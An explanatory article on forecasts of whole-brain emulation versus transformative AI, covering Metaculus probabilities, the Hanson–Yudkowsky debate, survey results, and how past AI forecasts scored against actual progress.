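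In the same experiment, Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose function in real flies is known, and only seven met the criteria they had set in advance. Some failed because the wiring map doesn't show electrical connections between neurons or the brain's background activity. The software that infers each neuron's chemical signal from images also misclassified an important inhibitory neuron as excitatory. With the wiring as mapped, an odour activated 68% of the neurons in one memory centre, compared with 5% to 10% in a living fly. The legs also followed a fixed rule for stepping, so the network controlled the body's direction more than its steps.

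Better maps will help with some of these problems. In September, Januszewski and Jain announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons. The map took a decade to make, and they still describe modelling a human brain as out of reach.

Mouse research is much further behind. A simulation that *CerebroSim* cites covers a whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion connections. The best wiring map covers only a cubic millimetre, so most of those connections must be estimates. An American government programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to be equipped to map a whole one by 2033. According to *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, Eon wants to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years.

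### Earlier promises

Eon's deadline resembles earlier promises that failed. The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to build detailed simulations of brain tissue. In 2009 he told an audience in Oxford that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. In 2015 the project published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, or one neuron for every 2.8 million in a human brain. The project closed at the end of 2024 without having emulated any animal.

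Markram also helped launch the Human Brain Project, which received about €600 million from the European Union and others between 2013 and 2023. Its early plans included a simulation of the whole human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its aims and management, and the project later concentrated on brain atlases and shared computing tools. Many researchers use these, but the project did not produce a whole-brain emulation.

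In both cases the person giving the date was also asking for money to meet it, so there is good reason to discount such dates heavily. The failures are weaker evidence against cautious forecasts. Sandberg's model gave emulation almost no chance of arriving before 2030, so its absence today fits that forecast.

A new Stanford initiative intends to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about the project's feasibility and usefulness. The initiative could succeed without producing an emulation, because a model can learn to reproduce recorded activity without copying anyone's wiring. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) places a model based on a primate's wiring about ten years away.

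### Current estimates

Schons expects the first accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, within three to eight years. Many fly neuroscientists thought it was decades away, according to Preserving Hope. If a small emulation succeeds, Schons's optimistic guess is a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later than that, between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

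Schons's forecast is also for an easier milestone than uploading a particular person, which would take longer. The first human emulation would probably combine data from many brains, and would behave like a typical person without having any one person's memories or personality.

The combined answer of 173 Metaculus forecasters to *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) is November 2073. The range shown beside a related Metaculus question, *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016), runs from January 2042 to 2207. Metaculus normally shows the middle half of a forecast this way, which would mean a one-in-four chance of emulation by the start of 2042 and a one-in-four chance that it comes after 2207.

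The Metaculus median is within a decade of Sandberg's 2064, but the two forecasts differ on the near future. The chance of emulation before 2040 was 2.4% in Sandberg's model, about a tenth of the chance Metaculus forecasters give it by 2042. The forecasters may expect AI to speed up the research, an effect Sandberg's model doesn't include. That difference matters more than the similar medians to anyone deciding whether to prepare for emulation in the next 15 years.

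## Estimating which arrives first

Sandberg's 2014 model put the median date for emulation at 2064. In the same year, Bostrom cited a survey in The Conversation that gave human-level AI a 50% chance of existing by 2050. AI had the earlier median, but the probability that emulation would come first also depends on how uncertain each date is and whether the two technologies tend to arrive early or late together.

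### From two timelines to one probability

Suppose that both forecasts are bell curves, with medians of 2050 for transformative AI and 2064 for whole-brain emulation, and that the arrival dates are independent. Emulation then comes first about 2% of the time if each curve has a standard deviation of 5 years, and about 31% of the time if each has a standard deviation of 20 years.

The technology with the later median arrival date can even be more likely to arrive first. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will arrive in either 2040 (51%) or 2100 (49%), and emulation in either 2035 (49%) or 2060 (51%). The medians are 2040 for AI and 2060 for emulation. But emulation comes first if it arrives in 2035, or if it arrives in 2060 and AI arrives in 2100. If the two dates are independent, the chance of this is 49% + (51% × 49%), or about 74%.

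For any two independent dates, the general formula is:

P(emulation first) = ∫ f_W(t) × [1 − F_A(t)] dt

Here f_W(t) is the probability density of emulation arriving at time t, and F_A(t) is the chance that AI has arrived by then. In practice, you can multiply the chance that emulation arrives in each year by the chance that AI still hasn't, then add up the results. If emulation has a 2% chance of arriving in 2045, and there is a 30% chance that AI still hasn't arrived, 2045 adds 0.6 percentage points to the chance that emulation comes first.

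The formula becomes very simple if each technology has a constant hazard, meaning that its chance of arriving in the next year, if it hasn't arrived already, never changes. A technology whose median is m years away then has a hazard of ln 2 ÷ m. The chance that emulation comes first is its share of the two hazards combined, which works out as:

P(emulation first) = m_A ÷ (m_A + m_W)

where m_A and m_W are the numbers of years from now to the AI and emulation medians. In 2014, medians of 2050 and 2064 were 36 and 50 years away, so the chance was 36 ÷ 86, or about 42%. In late 2026, someone who expects AI around 2030 and accepts the Metaculus date of 2073 for emulation has medians 4 and 47 years away, and the chance is 4 ÷ 51, or about 8%. Nearly all of the fall comes from the earlier date for AI.

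### Why Metaculus forecasters say 1%

Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) asks about the order directly. In October 2025, the combined forecast of 434 people gave emulation a 1% chance of coming first. A separate Metaculus question on whether mind uploading will happen before AGI also stood at 1%.

The 8% is too high because a constant hazard gives emulation about a 1.5% chance of arriving within the next year. Half of the 8% comes from futures in which somebody emulates a human brain within four years. That is unrealistic because several necessary components don't exist yet. According to Schons, an emulation needs at least a wiring diagram, models of hormones and of some cells other than neurons, accurate neural activity, and a way for the wiring to change with experience. No existing model of any brain includes all of these.

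A better calculation gives emulation no chance at all for the first d years and a constant hazard after that, while keeping its median at 2073. The chance that emulation comes first is then the chance that AI takes longer than d years, multiplied by emulation's chance of winning from that point on:

P(emulation first) = 2^(−d/m_A) × m_A ÷ (m_A + m_W − d)

| Median date for AI | No delay | Emulation impossible for 10 years | Emulation impossible for 15 years |
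|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Late 2050s | 40% | 36% | 35% |

With a delay of 10 to 15 years and AI expected around 2030, the result is close to the Metaculus figure. The second row uses the date implied by the LEAP experts' answers, including the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century. With that date, the delay makes little difference, and emulation would still have about a one-in-three chance of arriving first. The 1% therefore depends on expecting AI soon as well as on emulation's missing components. The Metaculus question also closes at the start of 2060, which may exclude cases where emulation arrives first but after that date.

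Eon Systems' virtual fly is weak evidence that a human brain emulation is near, because its software relied on hand-picked links and a separate program for movement. *The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint on the ethics of digital minds, treats the fly as a threshold, with mouse and human brains as the next targets. Anyone who agrees with that view would expect emulation sooner.

### Why the two dates are linked

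All of these calculations assume that the two arrival dates are independent. If they are not, 1 − F_A(t) must be replaced by the probability that AI has not arrived by time t *given that emulation arrives at t*, which can be very different.

The two arrival dates are linked partly because the technologies share inputs. Eth identifies computing hardware as the only major technology that emulation, neuromorphic AI and de novo AI all directly require. Emulation and neuromorphic AI also both need neuroscience, though emulation needs more detail and neuromorphic AI needs more understanding of principles. Faster progress in a shared input brings both dates forward, so the gap between them varies less than if the dates were independent. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 20 years, a correlation of 0.5 lowers emulation's chance of coming first from 31% to 24%.

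Emulation research can also lead to neuromorphic AI before it produces an emulation, as Bostrom expected. If it does, AI will probably have arrived already in the futures where emulation research goes well.

In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) suggested that emulation could bring an unusually sudden jump in ability, because its builders would in effect be stealing a finished technology. Grace compared this to picking the lock on a box of advanced nanotechnology, where slightly better lockpicks achieve nothing until the box opens. Paul Christiano replied that researchers can learn useful principles from a brain long before they can copy one, and that these would probably speed up AI. Christiano thought emulation would come first only if scanning and computing improved a great deal while understanding of the brain stayed poor.

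AI could speed up emulation, which makes comparing medians especially misleading. A forecaster might be sure that emulation will arrive exactly three years after AI, because only advanced AI could solve the remaining problems. If their medians are 2035 for AI and 2038 for emulation, the constant-hazard formula gives emulation a 43% chance of coming first, even though the forecaster considers that impossible. To estimate the order, forecasters need to ask how soon emulation would arrive *without* human-level AI. Published emulation dates often don't separate that case from emulation achieved with AI's help.

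Schons expects AI to help enormously with some stages but doubts that the gains will multiply through dozens of interdependent steps, because many involve handling living or preserved tissue, which takes time however good the software is.

### The case for emulation first

The best-known disagreement about which will arrive first is between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky. It was part of a wider debate about how suddenly machine intelligence would transform the world, which they and their colleagues carried on in essays from 2008. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which compares the pair's predictions with later events, reports that Hanson thought emulation was only slightly more likely than AI to come first. Yudkowsky expected AI to come first. Both were very unsure about the dates.

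The main argument for emulation, which Hanson explained in Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, is that engineers could copy a brain without learning how it works. He compared this to running an old program on a new computer. You could study what the program does and write another that behaves the same way, or you could write an emulator, which makes the new computer act like the old one, without learning how the program works. Bostrom agreed that copying a brain would take very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. AI researchers, by contrast, seemed to need an unknown number of discoveries about intelligence itself.

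Progress towards emulation was also easier to measure. In an online discussion, one supporter compared emulation to the moon landing as it looked in 1962, because it was mostly a matter of scaling up, although it would take much longer than a decade. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expected cheap emulations within perhaps a century, so the argument depended on slow progress in AI as well as on emulation being feasible.

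Programmers who emulate an old machine usually have an exact description of it, but neuroscientists have no such description of brain cells, which weakens the comparison with old software. The largest gap may be in the rules for how connections between neurons change over hours and days. To learn these rules directly, researchers would have to watch the same connections repeatedly in an intact brain, but the methods with high enough resolution to show the connections destroy the tissue. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo by a writer using the name djbinder, warns that slightly wrong rules could change an emulation's learning, emotions and personality, much as long-term drug use changes a person's.

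### The case for AI first

Yudkowsky's main argument was historical. Engineers have usually reproduced a useful natural ability by working out what makes it possible and then building something different. Cars don't copy the biochemistry of horses, and sonar doesn't copy that of bats. In 1890 a machine that flapped like a bird would have been easier to imagine than an aeroplane, but the aeroplane came first. Yudkowsky thought that emulation seemed more feasible than AI only because people could picture the steps, and that not knowing how intelligence works was no evidence that it would stay mysterious. The argument was only about order, in the same way that someone in 1880 could have guessed that aeroplanes would come before artificial birds without knowing when either would appear.

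Hanson's software example is one reply, since programmers routinely copy programs they don't understand. Chemistry may offer another. Schons points out that many drugs and materials are based on natural ones, and a chemist can copy a useful plant molecule before anyone knows how it works. But a molecule is far simpler than a brain, and a program is already in a form that computers can read.

Eth gives a more specific reason to expect emulation to be late. Much of the brain's information processing happens inside cells and at the connections between them, and it involves around 200 less common signalling chemicals as well as the ten or so common ones. Eth therefore doubts that anyone will achieve emulation without nanoscale probes that can observe these processes in a living brain. Designers of neuromorphic AI could fill gaps in their knowledge with their own methods, but researchers building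 an emulation would have to find out what the brain does. The 2026 memo is more hopeful, suggesting that researchers could grow neurons in the laboratory, stimulate them and examine them at different times, or perhaps derive the rules these processes follow from molecular simulations.

AI progress up to late 2026 supports Yudkowsky's view of which will arrive first. Developers train the strongest AI systems on text and other data, and none came from a brain scan. AI also has measurable trends of its own now, such as METR's time horizons. Investors favour AI too. The memo estimates that emulation receives perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI receives hundreds of billions. Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people worldwide who work on emulation.

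Yudkowsky's conclusion has held up better than the reasons for it. Engineers built language models without first working out how intelligence works, and they understand much less about how a trained model produces its answers than about how to train it. In 2008 Yudkowsky also guessed that a mind as capable as a person's could run on an ordinary desktop computer of the time. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* finds Hanson's emphasis on computing power much closer to what happened. But Hanson had also thought well of Cyc, a project whose staff entered millions of separate facts by hand. Language models learned from existing text instead, so their developers didn't need Cyc or a scanned brain.

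The same review says Yudkowsky's view of which would come first has been far more accurate so far, but counts this only slightly in his favour because both men allowed for a wide range of dates. Someone who gave emulation a 55% chance of coming first and AI 45% would not be badly wrong if AI came first.

### The 2025 survey on digital minds

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including specialists in digital minds, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked respondents to consider only systems that could be benefited or harmed at least about as much as a typical human.

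Of the respondents, 89% thought it unlikely that digital minds would arrive before AGI. The median probability was 27.5%, but the answers formed two groups, one near zero and one around 50%. Respondents also divided 100% among the possible kinds of first digital mind:

| First digital mind | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning system | 50% | 47.1% |
| Brain simulation | 15% | 18.0% |
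| Another type, such as neuromorphic | 10% | 12.2% |
| None will ever exist | 20% | 24.5% |

The 15% for brain simulations is much higher than the 1% on Metaculus, but the two are compatible because the first digital minds could arrive after AGI. Someone might expect AGI in 2030, believe that machine-learning systems can never be conscious, and expect the first emulation in 2080. That person would give brain simulations a high chance of being the first digital minds and almost no chance of preceding AGI. Respondents considered brain simulations the kind of system most likely to be capable of having experiences in principle, with a median chance of 88% that some could, compared with 70% for machine-learning systems.

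Their reasons for expecting AGI first included stronger commercial incentives, the failure of past brain-simulation projects, and short AGI timelines combined with long emulation timelines. One respondent noted that before large language models, people had expected digital minds to come before AGI, and wondered whether the reversal was justified. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important. This could have raised the estimates for every kind of digital mind, so its effect on the expected order of arrival is unclear.

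### The 2026 memo and a long halt to AI

The 2026 memo estimates emulation's date separately with and without AGI. Without it, the memo expects emulation no earlier than the mid-2040s, and probably later. With it, the remaining work could take as little as six months if nearly everything succeeded at the first attempt, but more than a year is likelier:

| Step after AGI arrives | Time needed |
|---|---|
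| Learn the rules by which neurons work and change | 3 to 12 months |
| Scan and emulate a mouse, then check its behaviour | 2 to 4 months |
| Scan a human brain and reconstruct it | 2 to 4 months |

Physical work takes up most of this time. For example, each batch of laboratory neurons needs one to three months to mature, and even great intelligence could not eliminate that wait. The fastest schedule also assumes about $10 billion of equipment, so that thousands of microscopes can scan at once.

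The memo concludes that forecasts for AGI and emulation have essentially no overlap, because its author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. But LEAP's experts gave dates that overlap a good deal with the emulation forecasts.

According to the memo, emulations probably wouldn't help much even if they arrived in time. Each would need 10,000 to 40,000 advanced AI chips, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at no more than about five times human speed. At that speed, the four-year lead Salamon imagined would give emulated researchers 20 years of thinking time rather than 4,000.

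According to the memo, emulations would matter most if governments recognised the danger of advanced AI and halted its development for long enough to build and use them. The memo estimates that an extra $100 million for emulation research before AGI might bring the first emulation forward by 0.3 months. If a halt has the same chance h of collapsing each month, and emulation takes 12 months, the chance that this speed-up decides whether emulation arrives before the halt collapses is roughly 0.3 × h × e^(−12h). This is never more than about 0.9%, and the memo uses 0.3%. Multiplying this by a 10% chance that emulations would be useful, a 10% chance of a halt if they are, and a 10-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a permanent catastrophe gives an overall reduction in that risk of about three in a million. All of these numbers are guesses, and raising both 10% chances to 30% would make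 the benefit nine times larger.

In that scenario AGI has already arrived first, and the halt only gives emulations time to be useful. For emulation to come first, the halt would have to begin before AGI and last much longer, because researchers would lose AGI's help. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents similarly said that emulation before AGI would require a coordinated halt to machine-learning AGI.

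The delayed-hazard calculation gives a rough estimate of the effect of a 30-year halt to AI that starts now and leaves emulation research unaffected. It assumes medians of 2030 for AI without the halt and 2073 for emulation, with emulation impossible for the first 15 years. Emulation then has a 28% chance of arriving during the halt and an 8% chance of arriving first after it, so its chance of coming first rises from about 1% to 36%. Forecasters who gave such a halt a 5% chance would have to add nearly two percentage points to their estimate for emulation. The 1% on Metaculus therefore suggests that its forecasters consider a halt of that length very unlikely.

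## Testing the estimates against what happened

Nobody can yet check a forecast that human-level AI will arrive by 2050. But the kinds of people who give such dates have also forecast exam scores, the result of a quiz show and company revenues, and the dates for many of those forecasts have passed. Comparing them with what happened shows which groups have forecast AI well over a few months or years.

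### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. Of all the events they call 70% likely, about seven in ten should happen. Checking this takes many forecasts, because neither outcome of a single event would contradict a 70% forecast.

Good calibration doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use the announcement to decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score rewards forecasters for telling the wet days from the dry ones as well as for calibration:

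Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Someone who picks probabilities at random averages about 0.33, and someone who flips a coin to choose between 0% and 100% averages 0.5.

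Exaggerating makes the expected score worse. A person who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.25 if they say 90%.

Brier scores are not yet a very useful test of timeline forecasts. The median respondent in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 10% chance that HLMI would exist by 2022. It didn't, so that forecast scores 0.01. A sceptic who had said 1% would score 0.0001, and both are close to the best possible score of 0. The two would disagree most about later decades, and those forecasts can't be scored yet.

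### The Watson question

The 2011 Oxford poll included one question that was soon settled. A month before IBM's Watson computer played two human champions on the television quiz show Jeopardy!, Sandberg and Bostrom asked how likely it was to win. The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won. The squared error of that forecast is 0.355², or about 0.13, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

Individual answers ranged from 30%, which scores 0.49, to 90%, which scores 0.01. One respondent thought Watson had already won because they had mistaken a training match for the real one. The philosophers were the most sceptical group, with a median of 50%, but the differences between fields were not statistically significant, and respondents who worked in AI had no clear advantage.

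One question is far too little evidence to show that the group forecast well. If Watson had lost, the same 64.5% would have scored 0.42, and readers might have concluded that the group was overconfident. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who answered 64.5% to many independent questions would average about 0.229, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. They would need about 175 questions before that advantage was twice as large as the typical effect of luck. The 35 people who filled in the form don't count as 35 tests, since they all forecast the same match.

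Watson also already existed, and it had a scheduled match and some practice results. Someone could judge its chances well without knowing anything about when a machine might replace people in virtually all cognitive work.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala studied forecasts of human-level AI itself. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had searched the literature and found 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave some kind of date. Armstrong turned each of these into a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range.

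Converting the predictions into dates took a good deal of judgement. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later and cleaner version of the same collection, notes that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could become dates 50 years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

Armstrong and Sotala found that the predictions disagreed widely, often by 50 years, but that unusually many put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Of the predictions they classed as expert, 21 of 62 fell in that range, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed, most of them made before the 1990s, were spread over a similar range of waiting times. They concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from those that had already failed.

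Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, which the magazine editor Kevin Kelly named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. It holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so they rejected the law.

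That result doesn't rule out a looser version, in which people prefer dates they will live to see. AI Impacts provides better evidence. If people had this bias, older people would predict shorter waits, but age and predicted waiting time had almost no correlation (−0.017) in its version of the data, which has 65 predictions after the removal of duplicates and survey summaries. Many young forecasters do expect to live to see human-level AI, but a 30-year-old who predicts it in 25 years would expect that whatever their motives.

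### The correction to the expert comparison

The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. It did have a column describing how each prediction was made, where exactly 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority", the same as the supposed number of experts.

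The "expert authority" group seems to have included experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. AI researchers who offered a model or an argument went into the other group. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups because they had made several predictions. The similarity between the groups was therefore unsurprising and was not evidence about expertise.

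Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's field, and Grace published the result:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All predictions | 36% | 22% |

In the corrected table, people outside the field do put AI much further away than experts do, though Armstrong described the data as incredibly sparse. Every group except "everyone else" still tends to predict AI in 10 to 25 years. Selection could produce this pattern of differences, so the table doesn't show that experts are more accurate.

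In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and said that publishing the data had made it possible. Sotala still thought experts were poor at predicting when AI will arrive, because they disagree with each other, many of their past predictions have failed, and psychologists have found that expertise develops badly without feedback. Armstrong and Sotala had listed conditions under which experts tend to do well, such as repeated tasks, quick feedback and problems that can be divided into parts, but people who forecast human-level AI get almost no feedback.

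The failed predictions are weaker evidence than they seem, because only people who had expected AI by 2012 could have been proved wrong by then. Half of the dates in the collection were 2030 or later, so those predictions could not yet have failed.

It isn't necessarily irrational to keep saying "in 20 years" either. Someone who thinks AI has the same chance of arriving each year, about 3.4%, should put the median date 20 years away every time they are asked. But repeating the estimate is a bad sign in people who claim to be following steady progress towards a goal, because the wait they predict should get shorter.

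Public predictions may also be a poor guide to what a whole field thinks. AI Impacts found that survey respondents gave dates roughly a decade later than similar people did in public statements, presumably because people with surprising views are more eager to publish them.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament was a much better test, because participants gave probabilities for events that others could check. From June to October, its 169 superforecasters and subject specialists forecast 172 quantities and events about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, with rewards for explanations that made others' forecasts more accurate.

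By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily explain. Superforecasters and specialists both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the third percentile of the tournament.

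On AI the two groups differed more. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
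| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Treated as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad gets a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. The specialists' 8.6% gets 0.84. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that the specialists had expected a gold medal in 2030.

The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but expected too much from climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 320,000 and 600,000 tonnes respectively. A rule that technology arrives sooner than forecasters think would have improved the AI forecasts but made the climate forecasts worse.

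The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat a simple program that extended the existing trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either that program or one that predicted no change. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such questions favour simple rules.

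An earlier Metaculus tournament had a similar pattern. An analysis hosted by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The researchers in Grace and colleagues' first survey, in 2016, seemed to do better at first. They estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, and in 2023 Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts about right overall. By then AI could write school essays but still couldn't fold laundry. Forecasts can be about right overall and still include large errors in opposite directions, and this review came before the fastest progress.

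### Forecasts of benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

One group predicted 2025 fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter about AI. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were as follows:

| Measure | Earlier level | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
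| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
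| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The group's forecasts were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The largest errors were on revenue, which reached almost twice the expected level, and public concern, which hardly grew.

The FrontierMath result is partly due to timing. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and people who answered afterward took its score into account. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that o3's score of 24% was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement.

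The same people also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, about the same score as answering 50% to every question would give.

LEAP's forecasters, a broader group, expected much slower progress than occurred. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel's median expert predicted in late 2025 that the best AI would solve 14% of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% just after the survey closed, five years ahead of the forecast.

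A reader objected that this set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, but three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 had added only two to the number that some AI could solve. This makes the jump less dramatic, but the forecasts were for the best single model. Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025, possibly because the benchmark's problems change over time.

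Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most panellists, predicting that the best AI would score 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. These two scores may not be strictly comparable, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A model that solves a faulty problem correctly can still be marked wrong, so part of the rise may come from fixing those errors. Even so, a score that more than doubled in nine months would have surprised the panel.

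LEAP's forecasts of time horizons became outdated even faster. In April and May 2026, when the benchmark's record for 80% success was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what the record would be at the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, the superforecasters' 3.5 and the public's 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had predicted about 6 hours, and in October thought that forecast was on track.

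### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made the opposite error. In the scenario, AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent, both in 2027. It predicted faster progress than almost any of the groups above did.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each quantity, they estimated how fast actual progress was compared with the scenario. If the scenario allowed six months for a result that took nine, the pace was 67%. Overall, they estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

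OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion the scenario predicted, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The scenario also predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best AI scored 74.5%. The authors later lowered their estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research at the start of 2025, which put that measure behind the scenario too.

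The overall figure depends heavily on the grading method. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo considered the second method a worse guide. For time horizons, progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their original model but 66% of the pace on their published graph, because the graph contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo were also grading their own work, though they published the predictions and results so others could check them.

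A note added in July 2026 raised the grade to about 75% in light of later evidence, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%. The scenario was too fast, but stretching its timeline by a quarter would have made it a good forecast.

At 65% of the scenario's original pace, AI would take over programming and become superintelligent between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo shifted this window to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. The graded part of the scenario covers only its least extraordinary year, and its central claim, that automated research leads quickly to superintelligence, hasn't yet been tested.

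### Which groups came closest

In October 2026, Todd compared the main groups' forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, though a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have been quite accurate.

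Todd's record was mixed. In March 2025 Todd published an article arguing for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers said it repeated company hype. Of the article's rough predictions for the end of 2026, about three were on track and three or four underestimated the pace of progress. Of five formal forecasts Todd reviewed, three were within the stated range and two were far too low.

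Todd gives two main reasons for the misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and because it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. Todd had also assumed that scores on a benchmark would rise in a straight line. When an AI's score is low, doubling from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as doubling from 10% to 20%, so steady progress that barely changes the score at first soon produces large jumps.

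Other reviews have been more critical of optimistic predictions. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly review, found that most of the notable predictions it evaluated had overestimated AI, and warned that people who make such predictions are more likely to expect impressive results. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which collects the most prominent public claims, counted one success in five by August. The successful prediction was the Olympiad gold medal, and the failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

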